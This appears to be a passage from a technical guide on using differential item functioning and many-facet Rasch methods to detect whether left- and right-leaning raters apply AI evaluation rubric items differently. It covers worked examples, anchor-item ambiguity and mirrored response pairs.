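The natural logarithm of 2.07 is 0.73, so the value for the framing item is about 1.7 in size. Zieky gives the rules for sorting questions into three classes:

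- Class A (little or no DIF): the value is smaller than 1.0 in size or does not differ significantly from zero.
- Class B (small to moderate DIF): everything that is in neither A nor C.
- Class C (the largest DIF): the value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0.

ETS test developers choose questions from class A first. They may use a class C question only if the test's specifications require it, and they have to document why they used it and explain why the difference is not unfair.

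If all 1,200 verdicts on the framing item are independent, its value has a standard error of about 0.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.3, which puts the item in class C. But verdicts by the same rater tend to be similar, and if this made the standard error 50% larger, the item would drop to class B.

The cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. If one group passes half of the responses at a given rest score, an odds ratio of 1.89 means the other group passes 65%. If the first group passes 90%, the same ratio means the other group passes 94%. So even a class C item can have a small effect on scores if nearly every response passes it. The effect also depends on the item's weight. In the invented rubric from the first section, the framing item had a weight of 0.9 out of 2.9, so a 15-point gap in pass rates would move a response's average score by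 about 0.05.

An item classed below C may still belong in C. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true value is exactly 1.5 will produce an estimate below 1.5 about half of the time, however many people take part.

ETS calls one group the reference group (usually white or male test-takers) and the other the focal group, and a negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group. A political pilot has no default reference group. Swapping left and right changes the odds ratio for the framing item to 1 / 2.07, or 0.48, and reverses the sign of the ETS value without changing its size. Unlike test questions, rubric items usually have no answer key, so the figures for the framing item could mean that raters on the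 right overlook harmful framing, that raters on the left see it where there is none, or both. It is best to report the size of the difference and which side passes more responses, without treating either side as the deviation.

### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

Swaminathan and Rogers proposed a different test in 1990, based on logistic regression, and Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, then set the two methods side by side. For a binary item, the regression model is:

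ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

Here p is the probability that the rater passes the response, θ is the matching score, and g is 1 for right-leaning raters and 0 for left-leaning ones. The left side of the equation is the log odds of passing, in logits. β₁ measures how strongly the item is associated with the rest of the rubric, and β₂ and β₃ measure the difference between the two political groups.

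If β₃ is zero, the gap between the groups is β₂ logits at every rest score, which is called uniform DIF. For the framing item, with the three levels coded 0, 1 and 2, the regression gives a β₂ of about 0.73, the logarithm of the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. Adding the last term gives a β₃ of about −0.01, with a standard error of 0.17, so there is no sign that the gap changes with the rest score.

In non-uniform DIF, the gap between the groups changes with the overall score. Suppose right-leaning raters pass 70, 100 and 130 of 200 responses at the low, middle and high levels, and left-leaning raters pass 40, 100 and 160. At the low level, the right has 2.15 times the left's odds of passing a response. The odds are equal at the middle level, and at the high level the left has 2.15 times the right's odds. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1 because the two gaps cancel. The regression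 detects the difference easily, with a β₃ of about −0.8. On a real rubric, this pattern could mean that one side sees the item as closely connected with the response's general quality and the other side sees it as separate.

The review *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to run the regression test. An analyst can test β₂ and β₃ together, then look at β₂ alone only if the joint test is significant, or test each separately, which performed better in some simulations. Regression also makes it easy to add a third group, such as independents, or to adjust for other traits, though Scott and colleagues found few studies that had taken advantage of this. In the ratings of offensive comments that Pandita and colleagues reanalysed, Republican men and women behaved quite differently, so adjusting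 for gender would be sensible.

Researchers disagree about how large a difference must be to matter. One common measure is how much R², roughly the share of variation in verdicts that the model explains, increases when the group terms are added. The review compares two sets of cut-offs for moderate and large DIF. Zumbo and Thomas set them at 0.13 and 0.26, while Jodoin and Gierl set them at 0.035 and 0.070. An increase of 0.08 is therefore large by Jodoin and Gierl's cut-offs but negligible by Zumbo and Thomas's. Other researchers instead use the odds ratio or the change in β₁ when group enters the model. A developer who chose among these rules after seeing the results could flag nearly as many or as few items as they wanted, so they need to choose the rule before running the pilot.

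### Items with more than two levels

Many rubric items have ordered levels, for example from 1 (ignores opposing views) to 5 (presents them fully). Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, treats logistic regression as a single framework for binary and ordinal items. The ordinal version replaces the odds of passing with the odds of scoring at or below a given level k:

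ln[Pr(Y ≤ k) / Pr(Y > k)] = β₀ₖ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

The left side of the equation now concerns low scores, so a positive β₂ means that right-leaning raters score the item lower. This reversal is easy to miss in software output.

The model assumes that the group difference is the same wherever the scale is cut, whether between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. This may not hold for political raters. Left-wing and right-wing raters might agree about which responses ignore the other side completely but disagree about when coverage is good enough for a 5. The single odds ratio then averages a large difference at the top of the scale with none at the bottom. Testing each cut separately, as though it were a binary item, would reveal this. The test can also wrongly flag an item when one group uses the ends of the scale more freely than the other, even if both groups understand the item in the same way.

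A measure in scale points is easier to explain to the people who write rubrics. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997) examined several in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, including the standardized mean difference. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts one group's average item score from the other's at each level of the matching score, then takes a weighted average of the differences. If right-leaning raters average 2.4, 3.1 and 3.9 at three levels and left-leaning raters average 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. With equal weights, the result is 0.37 points. Testing organisations normally weight each level by the number of focal-group members at that level. Since neither political group is the norm, weighting by the number of members from both groups combined makes more sense for a rubric.

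An item's levels may also fail to work as intended. *Rating the Raters* had language models answer ten hate-speech questions, most of them on five-point scales. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, moving up one level sometimes required less than the move before it. The models' agreement on the violence question was still high (alpha = 0.758). When levels behave this way, merging neighbouring ones before testing for DIF is a reasonable repair.

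### Short rubrics and contaminated rest scores

All of these tests depend on the matching score. Test developers usually have dozens of questions to match on, but a rubric may have only a handful of items, which makes the rest score unreliable. A rater who misreads one sentence may take a point off one item, and on a four-item rubric that is a third of the rest score.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives an idea of the problem. If k items have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their total is:

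reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the correlation between items is 0.3. A rubric with four items leaves three for the rest score, which then has a reliability of 0.56. The rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments had 7 to 20 items, which would give reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.89. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, matching on a score with a reliability of 0.56 removes only 56% of the difference in general severity between two groups. The other 44% remains and looks like DIF. One sign of this is that the same group seems stricter on every item.

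Scott and colleagues recommend including the studied item in the matching score because several studies found that this makes DIF detection more accurate. Including the item counteracts the leftover severity, but it also adds the item's own political difference to a score that should be neutral. If left and right are about equally strict overall, matching with and without the item should give similar results. The results may differ in a short rubric, and a flag from only one method is weak evidence.

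DIF in one item can also make other items appear to have DIF, which Scott and colleagues call pseudo-DIF. When the matching score is the total, the log odds ratios of all the items add up to about zero. Suppose a rubric has four items, and one has true DIF of 0.8 logits while the others have none. If the compensation spreads evenly, the affected item will show about 0.6 and each of the others about −0.2. The true value is large enough for class C, but 0.6 logits is only 1.4 on the ETS scale, which is class B at most. With 20 items, the figures would be 0.76 and −0.04, and the distortion would hardly matter. With only two, both would show 0.4 in opposite directions, and we could not tell from the statistics which item has the true DIF.

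The usual remedy is purification:

1. Test every item for DIF, using the whole rubric for matching.
2. Remove the flagged items from the matching score.
3. Test every item again with the new matching score.
4. Repeat until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

ETS does a preliminary analysis of this kind before calculating the DIF values it uses. The remaining items serve as anchor items, which are assumed to work the same way for both groups.

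Zwick's review concluded that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also questioned the common belief that purification always makes results more accurate. A rubric with three items about harm might well have DIF in one direction, since whatever divides the parties on one item probably divides them on the others. If a rubric has one item on which the left is stricter and another on which the right is, their effects on the rest score roughly cancel, and removing them mainly leaves the rest score with fewer items. Zwick advises purifying when the pattern is unknown, as it will be in most first pilots.

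Scott and colleagues are doubtful about purification for very short rubrics, because removing each item reduces precision so much. They prefer investigating the reasons for the difference with qualitative methods, which in a pilot could mean asking raters to explain their verdicts. However, *A simulation study provided sample size guidance for differential item functioning* (2009) found that ordinal logistic regression can detect DIF in short scales, and several published analyses of health questionnaires have used scales with fewer than ten items.

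Adding items helps only if they measure something similar. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching on the total mostly matches students on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF even if they are fair. Rubrics often combine accuracy, tone, balance and length, which may have little to do with one another. If nine items concern facts and one concerns tone, two raters with equal rest scores judge the facts alike but may still differ in how strict they are about tone.

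If left-leaning raters' politics make them stricter by the same amount on every item, matching on overall scores removes the whole difference along with ordinary severity. DIF analysis can therefore find items that divide the groups more than the rest of the rubric does, but it may flag no items in a rubric that is slanted throughout.

### Published evidence on DIF by politics

No one seems to have published a DIF analysis of AI rubric items by rater politics. The closest work on AI applies the same ideas to other groups.

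*Rating the Raters* tested whether each of nine language models was stricter or more lenient on particular hate-speech questions than its overall severity would predict, using human ratings as the baseline. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 showed a significant difference, far more than chance would produce. All nine models were more likely than expected to answer yes to the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech. They were generally less likely than expected to answer yes to the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe items more literally than people do and apply the general label more broadly. Political groups could differ in a similar way, with one side taking an item's wording literally and the other more broadly, but this study has no data on that.

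Human raters of hate speech also differ in how they use particular criteria. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) grouped annotators by age and by personality and found that the factors behind their hate-speech judgments worked differently across groups. For instance, more and less conscientious annotators differed in how they treated content related to violence. These results come from many comparisons, some with p-values only slightly under 0.05, so the individual differences are less convincing than the general pattern.

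*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applied DIF analysis to AI benchmarks, with model families as the groups. The models are the test-takers, so its findings have little bearing on raters, but its check for consistency is useful. The researchers split their data in two and kept only questions with high DIF in both halves. Even among 250 questions selected this way, only 158 favoured the same model family in both halves. A rubric pilot could likewise split its raters in two and drop any flag that changes direction between the halves.

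Political scientists have more experience with this problem because they often compare groups on scales made of several survey questions. In *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use* (2013), Pietryka and MacIntosh tested scales of political knowledge from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of US voter surveys. The scales had 14 or 15 questions, such as what office a public figure held or which presidential candidate was more liberal. The full scales failed the test for nearly every grouping they tried, including gender, age, education and income, though they didn't compare parties. Six-question versions passed for most of the groupings. This suggests that removing troublesome items can help a lot, but they chose the six questions because they passed, so a fair test would need new data.

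Scholars use the ANES scales of authoritarianism, egalitarianism and racial resentment to compare Republicans with Democrats, which makes sense only if the questions work the same way for both parties. In a later article, *ANES Scales Often Do Not Measure What You Think They Measure*, Pietryka and MacIntosh conclude that the questions often do not. Questions about ethnocentrism also show DIF between liberals and conservatives, and more of it than between men and women.

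In most of these surveys, people report on themselves. *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* (2020) is closer to a rubric pilot because it covers questions on which everyone judges the same politicians. A conservative may place a Democratic politician further left than a liberal does, either because they see the politician differently or because they use the scale differently. A well-known method from 1977 assumes that everyone sees the politicians identically, so it attributes the whole gap to scale use. The 2020 article relaxes this assumption with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that all respondents place on the same scale. A pilot could similarly have every rater score a few short responses written to show an obvious level of the quality being rated. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters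 differ by the same amount on these as on the real responses, they are probably using the scale differently.

The survey research makes it likely that some political rubric items will show DIF by party, but we can't reliably predict from it which ones or how many. A survey question about equality is meant to elicit the values of the Republicans and Democrats who answer it. Raters are supposed to set their values aside and judge the response, which is much easier to do on some items than on others.

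## Separating strict raters from politically sensitive items

A low rest score could mean a poor response or a strict rater. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates response quality and rater severity separately. The facets are the things that influence a score, such as the response, the item and the rater, and the model places them all on a single scale in logits.

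### The four terms of the model

When rater j scores response n on item i, the model is:

ln[P(level k) / P(level k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that the rater gives level k and not the level just below it. It depends on four terms:

- θₙ is the quality of the response.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the item. Few responses score well on a difficult item.
- ρⱼ is the severity of the rater. A severe rater tends to give lower scores on every item.
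- τₖ is the threshold for level k, which measures how hard it is to reach that level from the one below.

A binary item has only one threshold, which we can set to zero. Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5 and the item a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.4, the log odds of a pass are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, a probability of 65%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.4, the log odds are 1.4, a probability of 80%.

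Raters can differ greatly in severity, and the usual statistics don't isolate these differences. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such differences as disagreement, although the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Correlations, however, don't reflect differences in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian essays. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but all 12 correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56.

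*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings of mostly AI-written news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and adjusting for this changed how the summarizing systems ranked. The paper also gave each rater a separate set of thresholds, which showed that one rater mostly used the middle of the scale. A political pilot might need separate thresholds if one side uses the ends of the scale more often than the other, but they are hard to estimate from few ratings.

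The model also needs overlap between the responses that different raters score, although not every rater has to score every response.

### Adding an item-by-group term

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic when raters are biased for or against some of the subjects they rate. A political reaction to an item's wording would also break the assumption. To test for one, an analyst adds a term for each item:

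ln[P(level k) / P(level k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ − γᵢGⱼ

Gⱼ is 1 for right-leaning raters and 0 for left-leaning ones, so γᵢ is the extra strictness of right-leaning raters on item i, beyond what their general severity predicts. A negative value means they are more lenient than predicted. The sign convention is the reverse of that in the logistic regression for binary items, where a positive group term meant that right-leaning raters passed more responses.

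If γ is 0.5 for "avoids harmful framing", the odds ratio is e^0.5, or 1.65. Right-leaning raters' odds of passing a response are then lower by a factor of 1.65 than expected from their severity, so a predicted 70% chance of a pass falls to 59%. On an item with several levels, the same odds ratio applies to each step up the scale.

Multiplying γ by 2.35 converts it to the ETS scale, so class B can start at about 0.43 logits and class C at about 0.64. Health researchers use similar limits. For example, *Developing a Cross-National Disability Measure for Older Adult Populations* counted a difference as DIF if it exceeded 0.43 logits with a p-value below 0.05. The γ term serves the same purpose as the Mantel-Haenszel test, but it also adjusts for each rater's severity.

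One can also look for political gaps without adding any terms. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe methods that fit one model to everyone and then compare people's actual answers with its predictions. If right-leaning raters score an item lower than predicted on average, and left-leaning raters score it higher, the item has a political gap.

The direction of these errors matters as well as their size. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, measured only the size, for eight people and 17 language models that rated 1,600 summaries. They called a summary hard to rate on an item if the errors were larger than the group's median. On factual consistency, 75% of the summaries were hard for the models and 51% for the people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Large errors could mean that an item is vague,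 like item B in the earlier example, so a pilot also has to check whether the two sides err in opposite directions.

### Differential rater functioning

γ compares how often the two sides pass an item, so it can miss a disagreement about which responses should pass. In the earlier example, the two sides pass equally many responses on item A, so γ is zero if they are equally strict in general, even though each side may have been strict with responses that favoured the other side.

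Differential rater functioning (DRF) occurs when raters' severity depends on the kind of thing they are rating. The traditional example is a judge who marks one group of students more harshly than another. An analyst tests for DRF by adding a term to the statistical model for each combination of rater and kind of response. The analyst can also use political groups of raters in place of individual raters.

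In a rubric pilot, DIF means that a political group's severity changes from item to item, and DRF means that it changes from one kind of response to another. The two can occur together, for instance if right-leaning raters are strict only on the framing item and only when a response leans left.

DRF can be mistaken for ordinary severity if most of the pilot's responses lean the same way politically. If nearly all of them lean left, right-leaning raters who dislike left-leaning responses will look strict. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* that raters' identities can have this kind of effect on hate speech ratings.

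### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a dataset around the many-facet model. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 11,143 American annotators rated them on ten items. The items range from sentiment and respect to dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and the last asks whether the comment is hate speech. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a severe annotator in this dataset is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

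Nobody could rate all the comments, so Kennedy and colleagues arranged the work as a network. Each annotator rated 20 ordinary comments, which overlapped with other annotators' batches, and six from a reference set of 70. These overlaps allowed any two annotators to be compared in the model, even if they had few or no comments in common. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%.

The annotators did not agree closely. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, report alphas below 0.5 on every item. They raised agreement by merging levels, for example by reducing the violence and genocide items from five levels to two. Kennedy and colleagues do not regard disagreement as a fault in itself, because a strict annotator and a lenient one should give different answers to the same comment. The model requires each annotator to be consistent enough for one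 severity figure to describe them well.

For this reason the researchers removed annotators whose answers were much more erratic or much more uniform than the model predicted. After this and other quality checks, 8,472 people remained. A political pilot should be careful with such a filter. Raters whose severity changes from item to item because of their politics will also fit the model badly, and removing them could hide the effect the pilot is meant to detect.

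The annotators also stated their political affiliation, so the corpus may be good for practising a political analysis. But it consists of social media comments, and some of its items are much more extreme than anything in a typical rubric for AI responses.

*Rating the Raters* (August 2026) used the same ten items to study nine language models. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models tended to rate the same comments as more hateful than the median person would. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of item and model, and found the 30 significant differences out of 90 mentioned earlier. They marked terms as significant at p-values up to 0.1. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant terms, so a few of the 30 could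 be false positives.

The study also tested for DRF, and 82 of the 126 terms for combinations of model and target group were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly stricter, reducing their odds of moving up one level by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. If people react to order in the same way, showing left and right raters the items in different orders during a pilot could make an order effect look like a political one.

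The models had a high alpha on the violence item even though its thresholds were out of order. In the Rasch model, disordered thresholds mean that at least one level is never the most likely answer for any comment. Raters can still agree well if they mostly use the other levels. The comparison is a little loose because the alpha comes from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds come from 5,990 others.

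This study shows that the method can find differences that agreement statistics miss, but its raters were language models, so it provides no evidence about how liberals and conservatives would use a rubric.

### Item effects are only relative

The main weakness of these models is that they can only show how an item compares with the other items. Suppose right-leaning raters are 0.9 logits stricter than left-leaning raters on four of a rubric's five items: "avoids harmful framing", "treats opposing views fairly", "uses neutral language" and "gives due weight to the people affected". On the fifth, "cites a source for each factual claim", they are only 0.1 logits stricter.

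Each gap is the right's general severity relative to the left's, plus the item's own political effect. With five gaps and six unknowns, the analyst has to add an assumption, commonly that the item effects average zero. General severity is then the average gap, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. The first four items each have an effect of 0.16, and the citation item has an effect of −0.64. On the ETS scale, the sizes of these effects are 0.4, well inside class A, and 1.5, the cut-off for class C.

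A developer who follows these results will rewrite the citation item and keep the other four. But the citation item may be the only sound one. The other four all depend on judgments about harm, fairness or importance, which are likely to divide left from right. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Right's general severity | Effect of each of the first four items | Effect of the citation item |
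|---|---|---|---|
| Item effects average zero | 0.74 | 0.16 | −0.64 |
| Most items have no political effect | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| The citation item has no political effect | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both sides are equally strict in general | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All four rows predict exactly the same verdicts. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that this ambiguity remains however large the two groups are, so adding raters would not help. The uncertain quantity in a school test is the difference in ability between two groups of students, which corresponds in a pilot to the difference in general severity between two groups of raters.

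The second row could also be true. Right-leaning raters might be strict about everything but read many claims in a left-leaning response as opinions, and so ask for fewer sources. Their general strictness would then barely show on the citation item.

Purification doesn't solve the problem. It would remove the citation item first, then stop because there would be no gaps among the other four. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that such methods assume a reasonably large set of sound items.

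Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, propose a more flexible method. They try many values for the difference between the groups and use the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to pick the one that concentrates the item effects in as few items as possible. Here the index reaches 0.8, the highest value possible for five items, when general severity is 0.9, so the method flags the citation item. The index also has a much lower peak of 0.2 at a severity of 0.1. Strobl and colleagues say that lower peaks can be informative, and this one would alert a developer to the third row of the table, though it would not show which row is right.

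These rules work well when most items are sound. In an example from Wallin and Huang, five items have true gaps of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and using the median gap as the zero point gives the right answer. If an analyst chooses the fifth item as the anchor, the three sound items appear to have gaps of −0.8. Strobl and colleagues stress that nobody can test from real data whether most items are sound, so the analyst has to judge whether that is plausible. The assumption is reasonable for a school test that experts have carefully reviewed, but much less so for a draft rubric about political fairness.

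According to *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research* (Hagquist and Andrich, 2017), a common way to handle a DIF item is to split it into separate versions for each group. In this rubric, splitting the citation item would leave only the other four items to link the two sides. All of the gaps between the sides on those items would then count as rater severity, and the results would appear free of DIF.

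The same caution applies to *Rating the Raters*, because each language model's item terms are relative to its own average severity. The models' leniency on the overall hate speech question and their strictness on the violence and genocide items could therefore be partly the same finding.

The data show that right-leaning raters are 0.8 logits stricter on each of the first four items than on the citation item, since this difference is the same in every row. Wallin and Huang note that such a contrast shows that two items work differently, but not which one is faulty. It is therefore best to report the original gaps next to the model's item effects, so readers can see what the zero point has hidden.

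### Adding factual anchor items

The analyst can choose between the rows by adding anchor items, on which politics should make no difference, such as "is under 300 words" or "gives at least one date". If right-leaning raters are about 0.1 logits stricter on these, the analyst can set general severity at 0.1 and flag the first four items. If they are 0.9 logits stricter, the analyst can set it at 0.9 and flag only the citation item.

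Factual items give raters little opportunity to be strict. A severe rater and a lenient one will count the same number of words. Suppose right-leaning raters are 0.9 logits stricter on every question of judgment, for reasons unrelated to politics. The gap on the factual items will still be near zero, so the analysis will wrongly flag the first four items.

Factual items can also violate the Rasch model's assumption that every item responds equally strongly to quality and severity. If an item responds twice as strongly as the others, a 0.4-logit difference in severity between raters will appear on it as a 0.8-logit gap.

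Items that need judgment but have no obvious political content, such as "is easy to follow" or "is well organised", are probably better anchors. Having several also helps. If their gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the anchors can't all be sound. Gaps of 0.1 on all of them would be encouraging, but the anchors could still share a political effect.

### Planting defects in responses

Both sides can also score nonpolitical responses with known faults, much like the anchoring vignettes described earlier. For example, a response about repairing a bicycle might have a fair version and one written with contempt for beginners. If the right's gap of 0.9 logits on the framing item appears only on political responses, politics is a more likely cause than general strictness. However, people may take more care over political subjects, and one side may do so more than the other.

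Planted defects can also show which side is departing from the item's intended meaning. Suppose the item is "presents the main opposing view", and a writer deletes that view from half of the responses. Both sides pass 90% of the intact responses, but left-leaning raters pass 50% of the defective ones and right-leaning raters pass 29%. The gap of 0.9 logits on the defective responses arises because left-leaning raters miss more of the defects, not because right-leaning raters are too severe.

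The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide what counts as a defect. People can easily agree that a deleted paragraph is missing, but a writer who plants "harmful framing" has to use their own idea of harm. The hate speech corpus has a similar limitation because, as Sachdeva and colleagues explain, the researchers themselves chose the reference comments as examples of levels they had defined.

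Raters' severity on obviously defective responses may also be a poor guide to their severity on borderline ones. Sunkavalli tested whether language models' severity depended on essay quality, using four sets of English essays. The models were harsher on better essays in two sets, showed no such pattern in one, and were harsher on worse essays in the last. If people's severity varies in this way, severity measured on plainly bad responses won't carry over to borderline ones, where political disagreement is most likely.

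### Using outside quality scores

A developer can also have people outside the pilot, such as a panel of experts, score each response on each item. The analyst can then see whether, on the first four items, the right is stricter than the panel, the left is more lenient, or both. A single overall quality score for each response wouldn't show this, because both sides rated the same responses and quality already cancels out of the comparison.

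Sunkavalli's results suggest that outside scores can correct some rater error but not all of it. Before adjustment, the language models' marks had a typical error of 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting each model's average severity using 100 human-marked essays reduced the error to 160, and a slightly more flexible correction reduced it to 154. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a general correction cannot remove.

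Sunkavalli also warns that the human marks contain errors and serve only as a reference point. Measuring severity from the models' own average changed how strict each model appeared but left the 219-point range between them unchanged. Similarly, an expert panel's politics affect which side looks wrong but cannot change the gap between left and right. A left-leaning panel will make the right look too strict on the first four items, and a right-leaning panel will make the left look too lenient. A balanced panel would probably fall about halfway, making each side seem off by around 0.45 logits in opposite directions. That treats the sides equally, but it doesn't show that the midpoint is the correct reading of "harmful framing".

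## When raters favour responses from their own side

Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning raters apply the item "treats opposing views fairly" to equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning responses. Both groups are more generous to responses that suit their own politics:

| | Left-leaning responses passed | Right-leaning responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
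| Right-leaning raters | 55% | 80% | 67.5% |

Each group of raters passes 67.5% of the responses, so their averages are equal. Matching on rest scores doesn't reveal the favouritism if left-leaning and right-leaning responses get similar rest scores. The two rater groups then have equal pass rates at every rest-score level, which gives a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio of 1 and no sign of non-uniform DIF.

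The interaction between rater group and response slant does reveal the problem. Left-leaning raters pass left-leaning responses 25 percentage points more often than right-leaning responses. For right-leaning raters, the same difference is −25 points. The interaction is the difference between these two figures, 25 − (−25) = 50 points. In logits, pass rates of 80% and 55% are 1.39 and 0.20, so the interaction is 2 × 1.19, or about 2.4. On either kind of response alone, the two rater groups differ by 1.19 logits, nearly twice the class C threshold of 0.64.

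The averages are equal only because the responses are evenly split between left and right. If 80% of them lean left, left-leaning raters pass 75% overall and right-leaning raters pass 60%. The odds ratio is then 2, or about 1.6 on the ETS scale, which is large enough for class C. If 80% lean right, the difference is just as large in the opposite direction.

The makeup of the rater pool also affects which responses pass. In a pool that is 80% left-leaning, left-leaning responses pass 75% of the time and right-leaning ones 60%. Training on these verdicts would reward a model for leaning left, even if a DIF test had not flagged the item.

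Agreement statistics are not very sensitive to this effect either. If raters judge independently, within-group agreement on a response exceeds cross-group agreement by the square of the gap between the groups' pass rates. Here the gap is 0.25, so the difference in agreement is about 6 percentage points, which a small pilot could easily miss.

### Writing mirrored responses

To measure the interaction, a pilot needs responses from both sides, preferably in mirrored pairs. The two responses in a mirrored pair are alike in quality and form but favour opposite political sides. For the earlier question about burglaries, both could cite the same crime figures, run to the same length and give one sentence to the opposing view. One would recommend more patrols and the other would recommend spending the money on youth services. Anthropic's paired prompts follow a similar idea. Anthropic says Claude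 compared argument depth, evidence and structure when it graded the pairs, and these are sensible features to match.

Both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, and the prompts need balancing. Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of responses to politically or emotionally charged prompts than of responses to neutral ones. If most of a pilot's prompts attack the left, the left-leaning responses will mostly argue with the user, while the right-leaning ones will mostly agree.

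The interaction can be measured even if the two responses differ in quality. Suppose the left-leaning responses in the example are better, and this raises their log odds of passing by 1 relative to the right-leaning ones, for every rater. Left-leaning raters now pass 87% of left-leaning responses and 43% of right-leaning ones, while right-leaning raters pass 67% and 71%. The interaction is still 2.4 logits, because a quality difference cancels out when both groups recognise it equally.

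Unequal quality makes either group's figures harder to interpret on their own. Both groups still favour their own side as much as before, but right-leaning raters now look almost impartial, at 67% and 71%, and left-leaning raters look extremely partisan.

Knowing that the responses are equal in quality also doesn't tell us which raters are mistaken. If all the responses are fair to opposing views, they should all pass, and raters are more accurate about their own side's responses. If they all misrepresent the opposing view, they should all fail, and raters are more accurate about the other side's. The second case is realistic because people may look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. Stray and colleagues cite recent research in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking.

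A pilot can include some pairs in which both responses are sound and some in which both contain the same planted fault. If raters favour their own side only on the faulty pairs, they are probably overlooking faults in arguments they agree with. If they favour it on the sound pairs too, they are also failing good responses from the other side.

### A regression with item, rater group and response slant

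The logistic regression for DIF needs two more terms to include the slant of the response:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = aᵢ + bᵢg + cᵢs + dᵢgs

Here p is the probability that a rater passes a response on item i. The variable g is ½ for right-leaning raters and −½ for left-leaning ones, and s is ½ for right-leaning responses and −½ for left-leaning ones. The coefficients have these meanings:

- aᵢ is the average log odds of passing the item.
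- bᵢ is the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning raters, averaged over both kinds of response.
- cᵢ is the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning responses, averaged over both groups of raters.
- dᵢ is the interaction. It is positive when raters favour their own side.

In the original example, a is 0.79, b and c are zero, and d is 2.4. Many analysts would use 0 and 1 instead of −½ and ½, which changes the meaning of b. With left coded as 0, b would be −1.19, the gap between the groups on left-leaning responses alone, and an analyst could easily mistake it for ordinary DIF.

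An analyst can interpret the interaction without anchor items, but can only measure the item effects in the Rasch model relative to the other items. If right-leaning raters are stricter in general, they are stricter with both left-leaning and right-leaning responses, so their severity cancels out when the analyst subtracts one pass rate from the other. An interaction of zero therefore means that both groups of raters see the same difference between the two kinds of response.

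Fitting the model to the whole rubric gives a value of d for each item. If d is 2.4 for "treats opposing views fairly" and 0.2 for "cites a source for each factual claim", partisanship is affecting how raters score the fairness item in particular. If d is about 2.4 for every item, raters are probably reacting to each response as a whole, and rewriting one item is unlikely to change much.

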